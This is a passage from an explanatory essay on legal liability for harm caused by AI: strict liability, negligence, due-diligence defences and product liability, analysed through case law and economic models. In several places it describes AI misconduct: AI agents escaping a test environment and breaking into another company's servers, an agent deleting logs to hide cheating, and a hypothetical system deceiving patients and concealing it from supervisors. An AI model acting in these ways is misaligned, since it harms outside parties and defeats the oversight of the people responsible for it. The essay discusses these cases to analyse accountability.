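The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers in Park's position must both correct violations and set up measures to prevent them, a duty that requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". But the law does not require the impossible, so an officer can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The officer must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it.

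This defence is narrow. Burger wrote that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president might still be able to prevent or promptly correct breaches of elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses. Delegation did not make Park powerless, and the FDA had already warned him by letter that his system was failing. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, an executive who knew that agents had escaped from one test environment could hardly rely on the same staff and safeguards for the next.

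Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, thought the majority had described a negligence standard, and he agreed with it. He objected that the trial judge had told the jurors little more than to convict Park if they considered him responsible. He also pointed out that, although Park's fines were trivial, the statute allowed a year in prison for a first offence and three years for a later one. By then, the argument from light penalties was weaker than when Jackson relied on it.

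### Resistance in Britain and Canada

British judges resisted strict liability more strongly in the House of Lords' decision in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford and let rooms in it to young tenants. She kept one bedroom and visited occasionally to collect the rent. While she was away, police found cannabis and LSD there. The magistrates accepted that she knew nothing about the drug use, but convicted her of being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25.

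The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction. Lord Reid accepted that strict liability was established for "quasi-criminal" acts, which Parliament prohibits in the public interest. But a drug conviction carried a stigma, and visibly unjust convictions would damage public confidence in the law. Strict liability would also have accomplished little, because hundreds of thousands of people let rooms or managed hostels, and even the most vigilant could not stop their tenants from smoking cannabis in private.

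English courts later turned this last point into a test. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* explains that the presumption that an offence requires a guilty mind stands, even in a matter of social concern, unless strict liability would encourage people to be more vigilant against the forbidden act. Some offences pass this test. The same collection describes newsagents charged with a strict liability offence after an employee sold a lottery ticket to a 13-year-old boy.

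Lord Reid also regretted that judges so often saw only two choices, a full guilty mind or no fault at all. Legislators could instead require gross negligence, or make defendants prove they had no criminal intention. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) made a compromise of this kind the general rule. The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company buried several freshwater springs under a steep mound of waste within twenty feet of a creek, and the waste polluted the creek. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors then charged the city too.

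Justice Brian Dickson considered the two main arguments for convicting without fault. The first is that people take more care if no excuse will help them. He found no evidence for this. A business that already takes every reasonable precaution may not take more if a court will ignore them, and an unjust conviction may lead to contempt for the law. The second is that courts could not cope if prosecutors had to prove fault in every petty case. This argument had little force because judges hear evidence of care anyway when they choose a sentence. Penalties had also grown, from $20 or $25 in the early days to thousands of dollars and possible imprisonment for repeat offenders.

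Dickson therefore recognised three kinds of offence. The Canadian labels are confusing because "strict liability" means the middle category, and "absolute liability" means what other countries usually call strict liability.

| Canadian category | What the prosecutor must prove | What the defendant can do |
|---|---|---|
| True crimes | The act and a guilty mind | Raise a reasonable doubt about either |
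| "Strict liability", the default for public welfare offences | The act | Prove, as more likely than not, that it took all reasonable care |
| "Absolute liability", only where the legislature is clear | The act | Contest only the act itself |

The defence in the middle row is called *due diligence*. The accused, which knows what precautions it took, must prove that it was careful. The court ordered a new trial so that the city could try to prove this.

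### Wootton's proposal and Hart's reply

Dickson's point about sentencing can also support the opposite conclusion. If judges will consider the defendant's state of mind when they choose a sentence, perhaps they should consider it only then. Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who sat for many years as a magistrate, argued for this in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963). She thought criminal law should aim to prevent harmful acts, not to punish wickedness. A death is equally bad for the victim whether it results from malice, carelessness or accident, so she considered it illogical to forbid only the malicious kind. She wanted courts to decide first whether the defendant did the forbidden act, and only then to consider the defendant's state of mind, as evidence of what would stop the act from happening again.

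Suppose three drivers each kill a cyclist. One steered at the cyclist deliberately, another was reading a text message, and the third had a seizure that no doctor could have predicted. Wootton's court would convict all three, but might detain the first, ban and retrain the second, and withdraw the third's licence without implying blame. A conviction would no longer be a condemnation, and the difference between a prison and a hospital would gradually stop mattering.

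Hart replied in several essays in *Punishment and Responsibility*, arguing partly from fair opportunity. Under Wootton's scheme, people could no longer avoid the criminal courts by choosing to obey the law. Hart also foresaw much more official interference in ordinary life, because any accidental blow could lead to investigation and compulsory treatment. Some crimes, such as attempts, could not be identified without asking about intention. Finally, Hart thought the scheme neglected that people see one another's movements as expressions of choice. A law that treated those movements only as causes of harm would no longer reflect how the society it governs understands people. Hart had more sympathy for a moderate version, in which courts would postpone only questions about mental illness until after conviction.

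This reply is persuasive for human beings. Wootton was right that a preventive system needs to identify wicked people and also dangers that look harmless, but a conviction that might lead to compulsory treatment is a serious thing to impose on someone for bad luck.

Much less of Hart's reply applies when the defendant is an AI system. A model has no settled claim to plan its life free from official interference. Investigators can read its logs after every accident without intruding on it, though they may intrude on the people whose conversations the logs contain. A developer can also decide whether to retrain a model without treating its outputs as a person's choices. The response to the July 2026 incident was close to Wootton's order of questions. OpenAI quarantined a model because of what it had done, and investigators studied the agents' reasons to prevent a repetition.

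Hart's point about attempts still applies to AI, because it concerns what an investigator needs to know rather than what the defendant is owed. An agent that deletes log files to hide its cheating may take exactly the same actions as one that is clearing disk space. A developer that asks about the aim only after harm occurs will miss the first agent's deception. Even when the only purpose of judging an AI is to prevent harm, investigators must therefore sometimes ask about its intent at the beginning.

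Strict offences also weaken the objection that AI systems themselves should not be prosecuted because they have no guilty mind. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the comparison with strict criminal liability to argue that punishing AI would be coherent in theory. But they conclude that it would not be justified, because modest changes to the law for people and wider civil liability could bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

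Hart's reply remains strong when the developer on trial is a person who could go to prison. It is weaker when the developer is a company, which has no life of its own to plan. An undeserved conviction would still harm the company's employees and shareholders, but usually less than it would harm a person sent to prison.

### Failure to prevent

British legislators have included the due diligence defence in serious offences for companies. A company now commits a crime if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by someone acting for it. The fraud offence, the most recent, is in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. It came into force in September 2025 and applies to large organisations.

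The prosecutor must prove that a person associated with the organisation, such as an employee or agent, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. If a salesman at an energy firm lies to pensioners about their bills to get them to sign up, the prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew. The firm can escape conviction by showing, for instance, that it recorded sales calls, checked a sample of them and paid no bonuses for contracts that customers soon cancelled.

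Section 199 still requires a guilty mind, because someone must have committed fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. But the firm can be convicted for doing too little to prevent the fraud, even though only the salesman was dishonest. If an AI sales agent told the same lies by itself, the prosecutor could not identify a dishonest person, and the offence would not apply.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new offence to fill this gap. The prosecutor would have to prove two elements:

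- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The prosecutor would not have to prove any knowledge or intention on the system's part.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover a test like OpenAI's.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The burden is reversed because the company holds the evidence. If the company were prosecuted, the court would examine its safeguards in public.

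The proposal goes further than section 199 because it replaces the underlying crime with harm. The prosecutor no longer has to fit a machine's behaviour into the definition of fraud or hacking, and the AI system does not have to do anything that people would judge bad. A medical system like the one whose patient died of an undetectable allergy could satisfy the first element, and the company could then avoid conviction only through its defence. The proposal thus sets a stricter standard for the system than Hubinger's impact alignment does, while judging the company by the care it took.

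Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe sees this as an example of why civil claims are not enough, since a smaller company may have good commercial reasons not to sue. Damages also only move money between two parties, whereas a criminal court can publicly condemn the conduct, order a company to withdraw a model, and supervise its reforms.

Several details would need work. The words "developed and deployed" could leave out a hospital that misuses a model somebody else trained, or a developer that releases a model for others to run. The damage to Hugging Face might have fallen below the threshold, depending on where legislators set it. The American precedents give less support than they seem to. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as examples of separating the act from the fault. But in *Park* the government had to prove that the officer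 had the power to prevent the violation, while Slabe would require the company to prove that it took reasonable care.

The greatest uncertainty is what counts as reasonable. A food company can draw on decades of experience with rats, but AI developers have much less experience to guide them, and a precaution may look obvious only after an agent has exploited its absence. Other businesses already face this problem. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article on Canadian law, examines the role of hindsight in judging businesses that must design systems against events nobody has yet seen. Slabe's assurance that a responsible lab would have little to worry about depends on judges setting hindsight aside.

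### The case for strict offences

Slabe accepts strict liability for some purposes, including civil claims and regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. Slabe objects to it for serious crimes, because convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. Such convictions could also deter valuable work, since AI has far more beneficial uses than an activity like transporting nuclear waste. Slabe adds that legislators would be reluctant to create such an offence.

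Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, favours strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents create risks to society as a whole, such as by helping with biological or chemical weapons. The proposal is modelled on chemical pollution, for which companies can be liable without fault if their products get into rivers or the air. Several of the reasons for strict liability for chemicals and drugs also apply to AI. A single model can affect millions of people who cannot inspect it, outsiders struggle to prove what its developer knew, and the developer chose to enter the business.

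With a strict offence, the court would also not have to decide whether precautions were reasonable, a question on which the developers are often the best-informed witnesses. A due diligence rule gives a company reason to take the precautions a judge is likely to recognise, while a strict rule also gives it reason to look for ones that no outsider would know to ask for. This partly addresses Dickson's doubt about whether a careful business would do any more under a strict rule, although it does not supply the evidence he found missing.

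Krook acknowledges that after more than twenty years of research, people can still "jailbreak" AI models by getting round their safeguards with cleverly written prompts. If no amount of care can prevent this, developers are in a similar position to Sweet, who could not have controlled her tenants however vigilant she was. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can delay a model's release or restrict who uses it, and the potential harm is far greater than that of a tenant smoking cannabis.

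Setting the penalty is the harder problem. A fine light enough to be fair to a blameless company would barely affect a large AI developer, which could treat it as the licence fee that Frankfurter warned about. A penalty heavy enough to change the developer's conduct would face the objection that Sayre and Lord Reid made to severe convictions without fault. Strict offences are therefore better suited to duties that a developer can always fulfil, such as reporting an incident on time, than to a general duty to prevent its models from causing serious harm.

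## How negligence and strict liability change behaviour in tort law

A civil court that orders a blameless company to pay for harm does not condemn it or threaten anyone with prison, so the main objection to strict criminal offences has less force in tort law. Economists therefore compare negligence and strict liability mainly by how each rule changes what people do. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) set out the standard comparison. In its basic model, people take equal care under both rules, which helps to explain Justice Dickson's doubt that careful businesses take more care under a strict rule. But in the model, strict liability also gives people a reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

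### The right amount of care

Suppose a farmer wants to burn the stubble off a field beside a neighbour's barn. If the fire spreads, it will do $1,000 of damage. The farmer can take no care, pay $30 for someone to watch the fire, or pay $70 for a crew with a water tank. The social cost of each choice is the cost of the care plus the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the size of the harm. The best level of care minimises this sum.

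| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Social cost | Farmer's expected cost, strict liability | Farmer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Moderate (a watcher) | $30 | 5% | $50 | $80 | $80 | $30 |
| High (a crew) | $70 | 2% | $20 | $90 | $90 | $70 |

Moderate care is best. The crew costs $40 more than the watcher but prevents only another $30 of expected harm.

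Under strict liability, the farmer pays for both the care and any damage, so her costs are the same as the social costs and she hires the watcher. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard at moderate care. If she takes no care, she must pay for any damage, which costs her $100 on average. If she hires the watcher, she pays $30 and owes nothing even if the barn burns down. The crew would cost more without reducing her liability, so she again hires the watcher. The economist John Brown first proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care.

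Even with the watcher, there is still a 5% chance of a fire. The farmer bears that risk under strict liability, and the neighbour bears it under negligence.

Strict liability also requires less information than negligence. Under strict liability, a court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. To apply negligence well, it must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. Some precautions leave no evidence. A court can rarely find out how often a driver checked the rear-view mirror, so a negligence rule gives the driver little reason to check it. Under strict liability, the driver has a reason to check it because preventing an accident saves them money.

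### How much of the activity people do

Now suppose the farmer would gain only $60 from burning the field. Even with the best level of care, burning it costs society $80, so she should not do it. Under strict liability she expects to pay the full $80, so she does not burn the field. Under negligence she pays only $30 for the watcher, so she burns it and makes a profit of $30, while the neighbour bears an expected loss of $50.

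The rules have a similar effect on how often people do something. If the farmer has three such fields, and would gain $120, $60 and $35 from burning them, she burns all three under negligence but only the first under strict liability. Shavell calls the amount of burning she does her *activity level*. She burns another field as long as the gain covers her cost, which is x + p(x)h under strict liability but only x under negligence.

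Courts could treat too much activity as a kind of carelessness, but they seldom do. Shavell suggests this is because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. They could instead demand more care. If the law required the crew, burning the field would cost the farmer $70, and she would not do it to gain $60. Shavell shows that a standard somewhat above the ideal level of care can therefore be worthwhile. But a farmer with $120 to gain would then spend $70 on care when spending $30 would have been better.

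A negligence rule can also give companies too little reason to look for new precautions. If courts do not consider how much a company spends on that research, a company that takes all the established precautions is not negligent, however little it spends.

When the actor is a business, strict liability also changes behaviour by raising prices. Taxi firms that must pay for every pedestrian they injure will raise their fares, and people will take fewer taxis. Under negligence, a careful firm's fares leave out the cost of accidents that happen despite its care, so people take too many taxis.

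This advantage of strict liability is smaller when the victims are the firm's own customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning at a restaurant will take it into account when deciding whether to eat there, even if the restaurant is liable only for negligence. If they underestimate the risk, they will eat out too often, and strict liability corrects this by adding the expected cost of illness to the price of a meal. An AI developer's customers may underestimate the risks of its models, but they can at least consider them before buying, whereas Hugging Face had no such opportunity before OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

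### When victims can also take care

Suppose the neighbour can clear the dry grass around the barn for $5, which reduces the chance of a fire by a fifth. If the farmer has hired a watcher, clearing the grass lowers the risk from 5% to 4% and the expected harm by $10, so the neighbour should do it. Under negligence he will, because the farmer is not liable and the neighbour would bear the loss himself. Under pure strict liability he has no financial reason to, because the farmer must compensate him in full whether or not he clears the grass.

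Shavell therefore considers strict liability with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which careless victims bear their own losses. The neighbour then clears the grass to protect his claim, and the farmer still hires the watcher. Both take the right amount of care, as they do under negligence.

Activity levels are harder to get right because the neighbour also chooses how much to keep in the barn. Under negligence, the neighbour bears the remaining losses, so he thinks carefully about how much to store, but the farmer burns too many fields. Under strict liability with the defence, the farmer burns the right number, but the neighbour stores too much because the farmer will pay for the loss. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can correct both activity levels, because each of them would have to bear the whole loss.

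The choice then depends on which party's activity is more important to limit. Shavell uses this to explain why courts impose strict liability for explosives and wild animals. Keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous, while the people it might bite are mostly leading ordinary lives, and there is no reason for the law to make them go out less.

On this reasoning, strict liability is a good fit for harm that AI agents do to outsiders. A company can reduce its exposure to escaped agents by securing its systems, but it cannot reasonably leave the internet to avoid them. A contributory negligence defence could still shift some of the loss to a careless victim. The agents in the July 2026 incident used working credentials that they found exposed online. If the victim of such an attack had carelessly left the credentials there, a court might expect it to bear part of the loss.

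### When the actor cannot pay

If the farmer has only $500, she will treat $1,000 of damage as if it were $500, because that is the most she can lose. Lawyers call people *judgment proof* if they cannot pay the full amount a court might order.

| Care | Farmer's expected cost, strict liability | Farmer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $50 |
| Moderate | $55 | $30 |
| High | $80 | $70 |

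Under strict liability she now takes no care, because the watcher would cost $30 but reduce her expected payment by only $25. Under negligence she still hires the watcher, because that removes her liability completely. In this example, the farmer takes moderate care under strict liability only if she has more than $600, but under negligence she does so if she has more than $300.

Strict liability also no longer limits her activity. She expects to pay only $50, so she burns the field for a gain of $60 without taking any care, at a social cost of $100. The result under negligence is not ideal either, but the social cost is lower, at $80.

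Shavell (1986) proves the general result in *The Judgment Proof Problem* and considers several remedies, including making people buy insurance for the full harm they could cause. If the insurer can check whether the farmer hires a watcher, it would charge her $50 if she does and $100 if she does not. Burning the field would then cost her at least $80, as it did when she could pay for the damage herself. But if the insurer cannot check, the premium will be the same either way, and she will not pay for a watcher. Compulsory insurance can therefore make people less careful than they would be if they risked losing their own assets.

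Legislators could also require a minimum level of wealth, make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's accidents, regulate safety directly, or threaten careless people with prison. Each option has drawbacks. A wealth requirement, for instance, would exclude people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case.

The model leaves out legal expenses and assumes that courts measure harm correctly. Shavell acknowledged in 1980 that the model does not explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. He suggested that the cost of extra lawsuits under strict liability might be part of the reason.

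### Reservoirs and other dangerous activities

English judges imposed strict liability for some dangerous activities long before economists modelled it. The House of Lords decided *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1868. John Rylands had built a reservoir to supply his cotton mill, and the workers had found five old, blocked mineshafts in its bed. Nobody realised that the shafts were poorly filled and connected with the mine of a neighbour, Fletcher. Water broke through, and Fletcher eventually closed the mine and sued.

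According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), Fletcher won even though Rylands did not know about the connection. Colin Blackburn, a judge in the court below, had written that a person who brings onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it there at their own risk. Two reservoir disasters had recently killed 78 and 238 people, which may have influenced the courts.

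Later judges narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that a defendant is liable only if it could have foreseen the relevant kind of harm, though not exactly how it would come about. The tannery was not liable because nobody at the time could reasonably have expected small spills to pollute the water supply. English courts now treat the rule as a branch of nuisance that covers isolated escapes from land.

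Foreseeability also matters in other countries. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that even strict liability usually requires a foreseeable type of harm, and that some AI systems may cause harm of a kind nobody could have expected. It proposes a compensation fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for victims who would struggle to win in court. The July 2026 incident would probably meet the foreseeability requirement, because the agents were being tested on hacking and unauthorised access to somebody's computers was a foreseeable kind of harm, even if the agents' route was not.

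UK Human Rights Blog compares the escaped agents to the water in Rylands's reservoir, but considers English judges unlikely to create a new strict liability rule for them. Most such incidents could support a negligence claim, and companies will find it harder to call the next escape unforeseeable. A claim for interfering with another person's property might cover some of the rest.

American courts use a broader test from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 519 makes anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity liable for harm to people, land or goods, even if they took the utmost care. The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. For example, the strict rule does not apply if a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding.

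Section 520 lists six factors for judges to weigh:

- whether the activity creates a high risk of harm
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it occurs
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The requirement that reasonable care leave a serious risk fits Shavell's model, because the farmer goes ahead too often only if fires still happen when she hires the watcher. The requirement that the activity be uncommon fits less well, and Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop it. If burning stubble is dangerous despite reasonable care, it is no less dangerous when every farmer does it.

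Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, meet some of these factors better than others. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that, by their developers' own account, these systems' safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Very few companies train such models, although many people use them. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. A lawsuit over a model that helped someone release a toxic gas would therefore fit the doctrine much better than one over the Hugging Face intrusion.

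### Weil's proposal for frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the most detailed case for applying strict liability to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) observes that developers create risks for others without having to pay for them. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can measure them, but nobody can measure how much danger an AI developer's particular decision adds. Investigators can more easily trace harm to a developer after it happens, so Weil prefers liability to a tax.

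In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to negligence largely because it overlooks activity levels. When a driver runs someone over in an SUV, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. A court would similarly ask whether an AI developer had carried out the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. If the developer had done those tests, it would probably not be liable for a scam that somebody ran with a jailbroken copy, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

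This matters more for AI than for cars because the usual precautions may not be enough. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in a Lawfare article that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Weil argues in reply that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every standard and still create a serious risk. Strict liability would give that developer a financial reason to invent better safeguards or to postpone a release until they exist.

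Strict liability alone does not deal with the largest risks, because a developer that caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe, like the farmer with $500, could not pay for the damage. A large enough disaster might also leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

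Weil would therefore make developers pay for those risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a dangerous drug deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive another $20 million in *punitive damages* (damages beyond compensation).

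American law currently makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation. In this example, the punitive damages would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could change the rules to allow punitive damages in cases of negligence and strict liability too.

The estimate of the risk is a more serious weakness. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and the experts for each side could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate such risks when they decide how strict to be, before an accident has provided any evidence. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can revise a mistaken rule, while a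 single mistaken verdict might bankrupt a company.

The proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, they would probably be too weak to deter the worst risks. In an exchange about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepted that developers might learn to prevent near misses without doing much about catastrophes. Weil would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that developers gain most from preventing near misses in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely.

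Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes insurance requirements that would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would face a cost as soon as it deployed a dangerous model, even if no accident happened. Shavell's warning applies, because insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Weil acknowledges that insurers would need better ways to evaluate models.

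*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different rule, modelled on nuclear power liability. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, but only up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The limit would make the risk easier to insure. The paper argues that it would do little to make developers more careless about larger losses, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Weil objects that the limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, particularly since regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not a frontier model.

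The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law with no cap on liability. Frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. A large developer could probably pay for $1 billion of damage, but its incentive to take care would weaken as the possible harm grew beyond its assets. Because the strict rule would apply only after a catastrophe, it would not cover the smaller accidents on which Weil's proposal relies.

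### Useful activities

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. This fits the Restatement's last factor, the activity's value to the community. Calo adds that negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

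An activity's usefulness alone is not a reason to reject strict liability. If burning the field is worth $120 to the farmer, she will do it under either rule. The objection is stronger when other people share the benefit. Suppose the farmer gains $60, and the fire also kills pests that would have cost nearby farms $40. The total benefit of $100 exceeds the social cost of $80, so she should burn the field. She will do so under negligence but not under strict liability, because she would then have to pay $80 for a gain of $60.

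In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on the ground that AI developers may capture only a small part of the value of a new medicine or scientific discovery made with their models. Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits directly through grants, prizes and tax credits. A $40 subsidy would persuade the farmer to burn the field even under strict liability, and would give her no reason to burn fields that have no pests. Society also loses less under strict liability if developers can reduce the risks without giving up much of the benefit.

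In theory, the subsidy is better than exempting developers from liability, because an exemption rewards dangerous models as well as useful ones. But legislators might impose strict liability and never pay the subsidy, or pay it to the wrong projects. The case for negligence is therefore strongest for models with large public benefits and modest risks. If a model could help cause a pandemic, its public benefits would have to be enormous to justify making strangers bear the risk.

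Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to applying strict liability to AI as a whole, because an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson argues that negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most cases, and that legislators can write specific laws for activities that could be catastrophic. This argument is persuasive against a strict liability rule for all AI, but much less so against one that covers only the most dangerous models.

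### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for risks

A negligence rule can discourage companies from investigating risks. Suppose an AI company is considering a test that might show its model can help someone attack a power grid. If the test finds the danger and the company releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer can show the results to the jury. If the company never runs the test, the lawyer must persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have run it, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards.

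Under strict liability the company must pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. It gains little by avoiding the test, while running it might help prevent an accident. This is a considerable advantage of strict liability when developers are best placed to discover what their models can do.

Ramakrishnan replies that tort liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because they could be sued, and that no change in the liability rules can adequately solve this. Even under strict liability, a company's records can help a victim prove that its model caused the harm. Weil's punitive damages would give companies another reason not to disclose risks, because an internal estimate of a 0.2% chance of catastrophe could cost the company $2 billion. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check that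 developers are investigating the risks properly.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing from case studies in other industries that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers. In cybersecurity, for example, a company that learns of a flaw through coordinated disclosure has time to repair it before the public finds out. The argument is plausible when the company can fix what it finds. It is less reassuring for a developer that discovers a danger it does not know how to remove, and would have to choose between delaying a valuable model and releasing it with a record that it knew of the danger. Strict liability gives developers more reason to look for risks, but mandatory testing by outsiders would be more dependable.

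### Liability without a finding about the AI system

These arguments all concern incentives and who should bear the cost of harm. They apply to an AI developer because it can take precautions, decide whether to release a model, buy insurance and pay damages. A court does not have to decide whether the model intended anything, because liability falls on the developer, as it fell on the reservoir's owner in Rylands. Under the Future of Life Institute proposal, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted on its own" or appeared to have intent.

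The model's apparent aims can still be useful evidence. In Weil's example, the deception of the patients matters because a system that deceives its supervisors in a drug trial might also do so when more is at stake. Ramakrishnan would let a jury consider a negligence claim without further proof of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled a deliberate tort or a crime. Under both proposals, the court would use the system's behaviour to judge how much danger the developer had created or how much care the developer had taken, without having to find the system itself guilty.

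## Product liability and the fault test inside it

Product liability is strict, but it covers only defective products, so a knife manufacturer does not have to pay every cook who cuts a finger. The test for some defects is close to negligence, and most claims about harmful AI outputs concern such defects.

### From an exploding bottle to a general rule

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. She could not identify any mistake by the company that had filled it. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), most of the judges on the Supreme Court of California upheld her award. They inferred negligence from the explosion, since sound bottles do not usually explode when handled carefully.

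Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but wanted to drop the requirement of negligence. He argued that because juries could reject even strong evidence of a company's care, judges were already close to imposing liability without fault and should do so openly. He also argued that manufacturers can foresee some dangers and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot, and that an injured customer rarely knows enough about the factory to show what went wrong. Finally, the cost of an injury might ruin one person, but a manufacturer can insure against it and add the cost of the insurance to the price of every bottle.

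Sugarman (2020) calls these arguments highly pragmatic, and none of them depends on blaming the company. Traynor also noted that California already convicted food companies without proof of fault when they sold adulterated food, and he saw no reason to protect people less from other dangerous goods. But he would have limited the manufacturer's liability to the safety of its product in "normal and proper use".

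Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote the opinion that made strict liability the law in California. William Greenman's wife had given him a Christmas present of a Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe. He was using it to shape a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer objected that he had waited more than ten months to complain that it had broken its warranty of the tool's quality.

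In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the Supreme Court of California ruled that Greenman did not need a warranty to hold the manufacturer liable. A manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that customers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Justice Traynor wrote that the purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of these injuries, rather than the injured people, who are "powerless to protect themselves".

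The American Law Institute included a similar rule in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), and most states adopted it. A seller is liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the injured person.

Traynor's reasons apply unevenly to AI. His argument about control is stronger for an online chatbot than it was for bottles, because the developer can monitor, change or withdraw the chatbot at any time, while a bottler can do little about a bottle after delivering it. Spreading the cost is also easy for ordinary injuries. If a company with a million subscribers paid $5 million a year to injured users, each subscriber's share would be about 42 cents a month.

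Traynor's argument about proof is more complicated for AI, because he assumed that the manufacturer understood its own process. An AI developer knows how it trained and tested a model, but often cannot explain why the model produced a particular output. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, compare training to growing something rather than building it, and say that even a system's designers may not understand how it reaches its decisions. A rule that required no explanation from either side would avoid this problem, but the tests for a defect often require one.

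### Three kinds of defect

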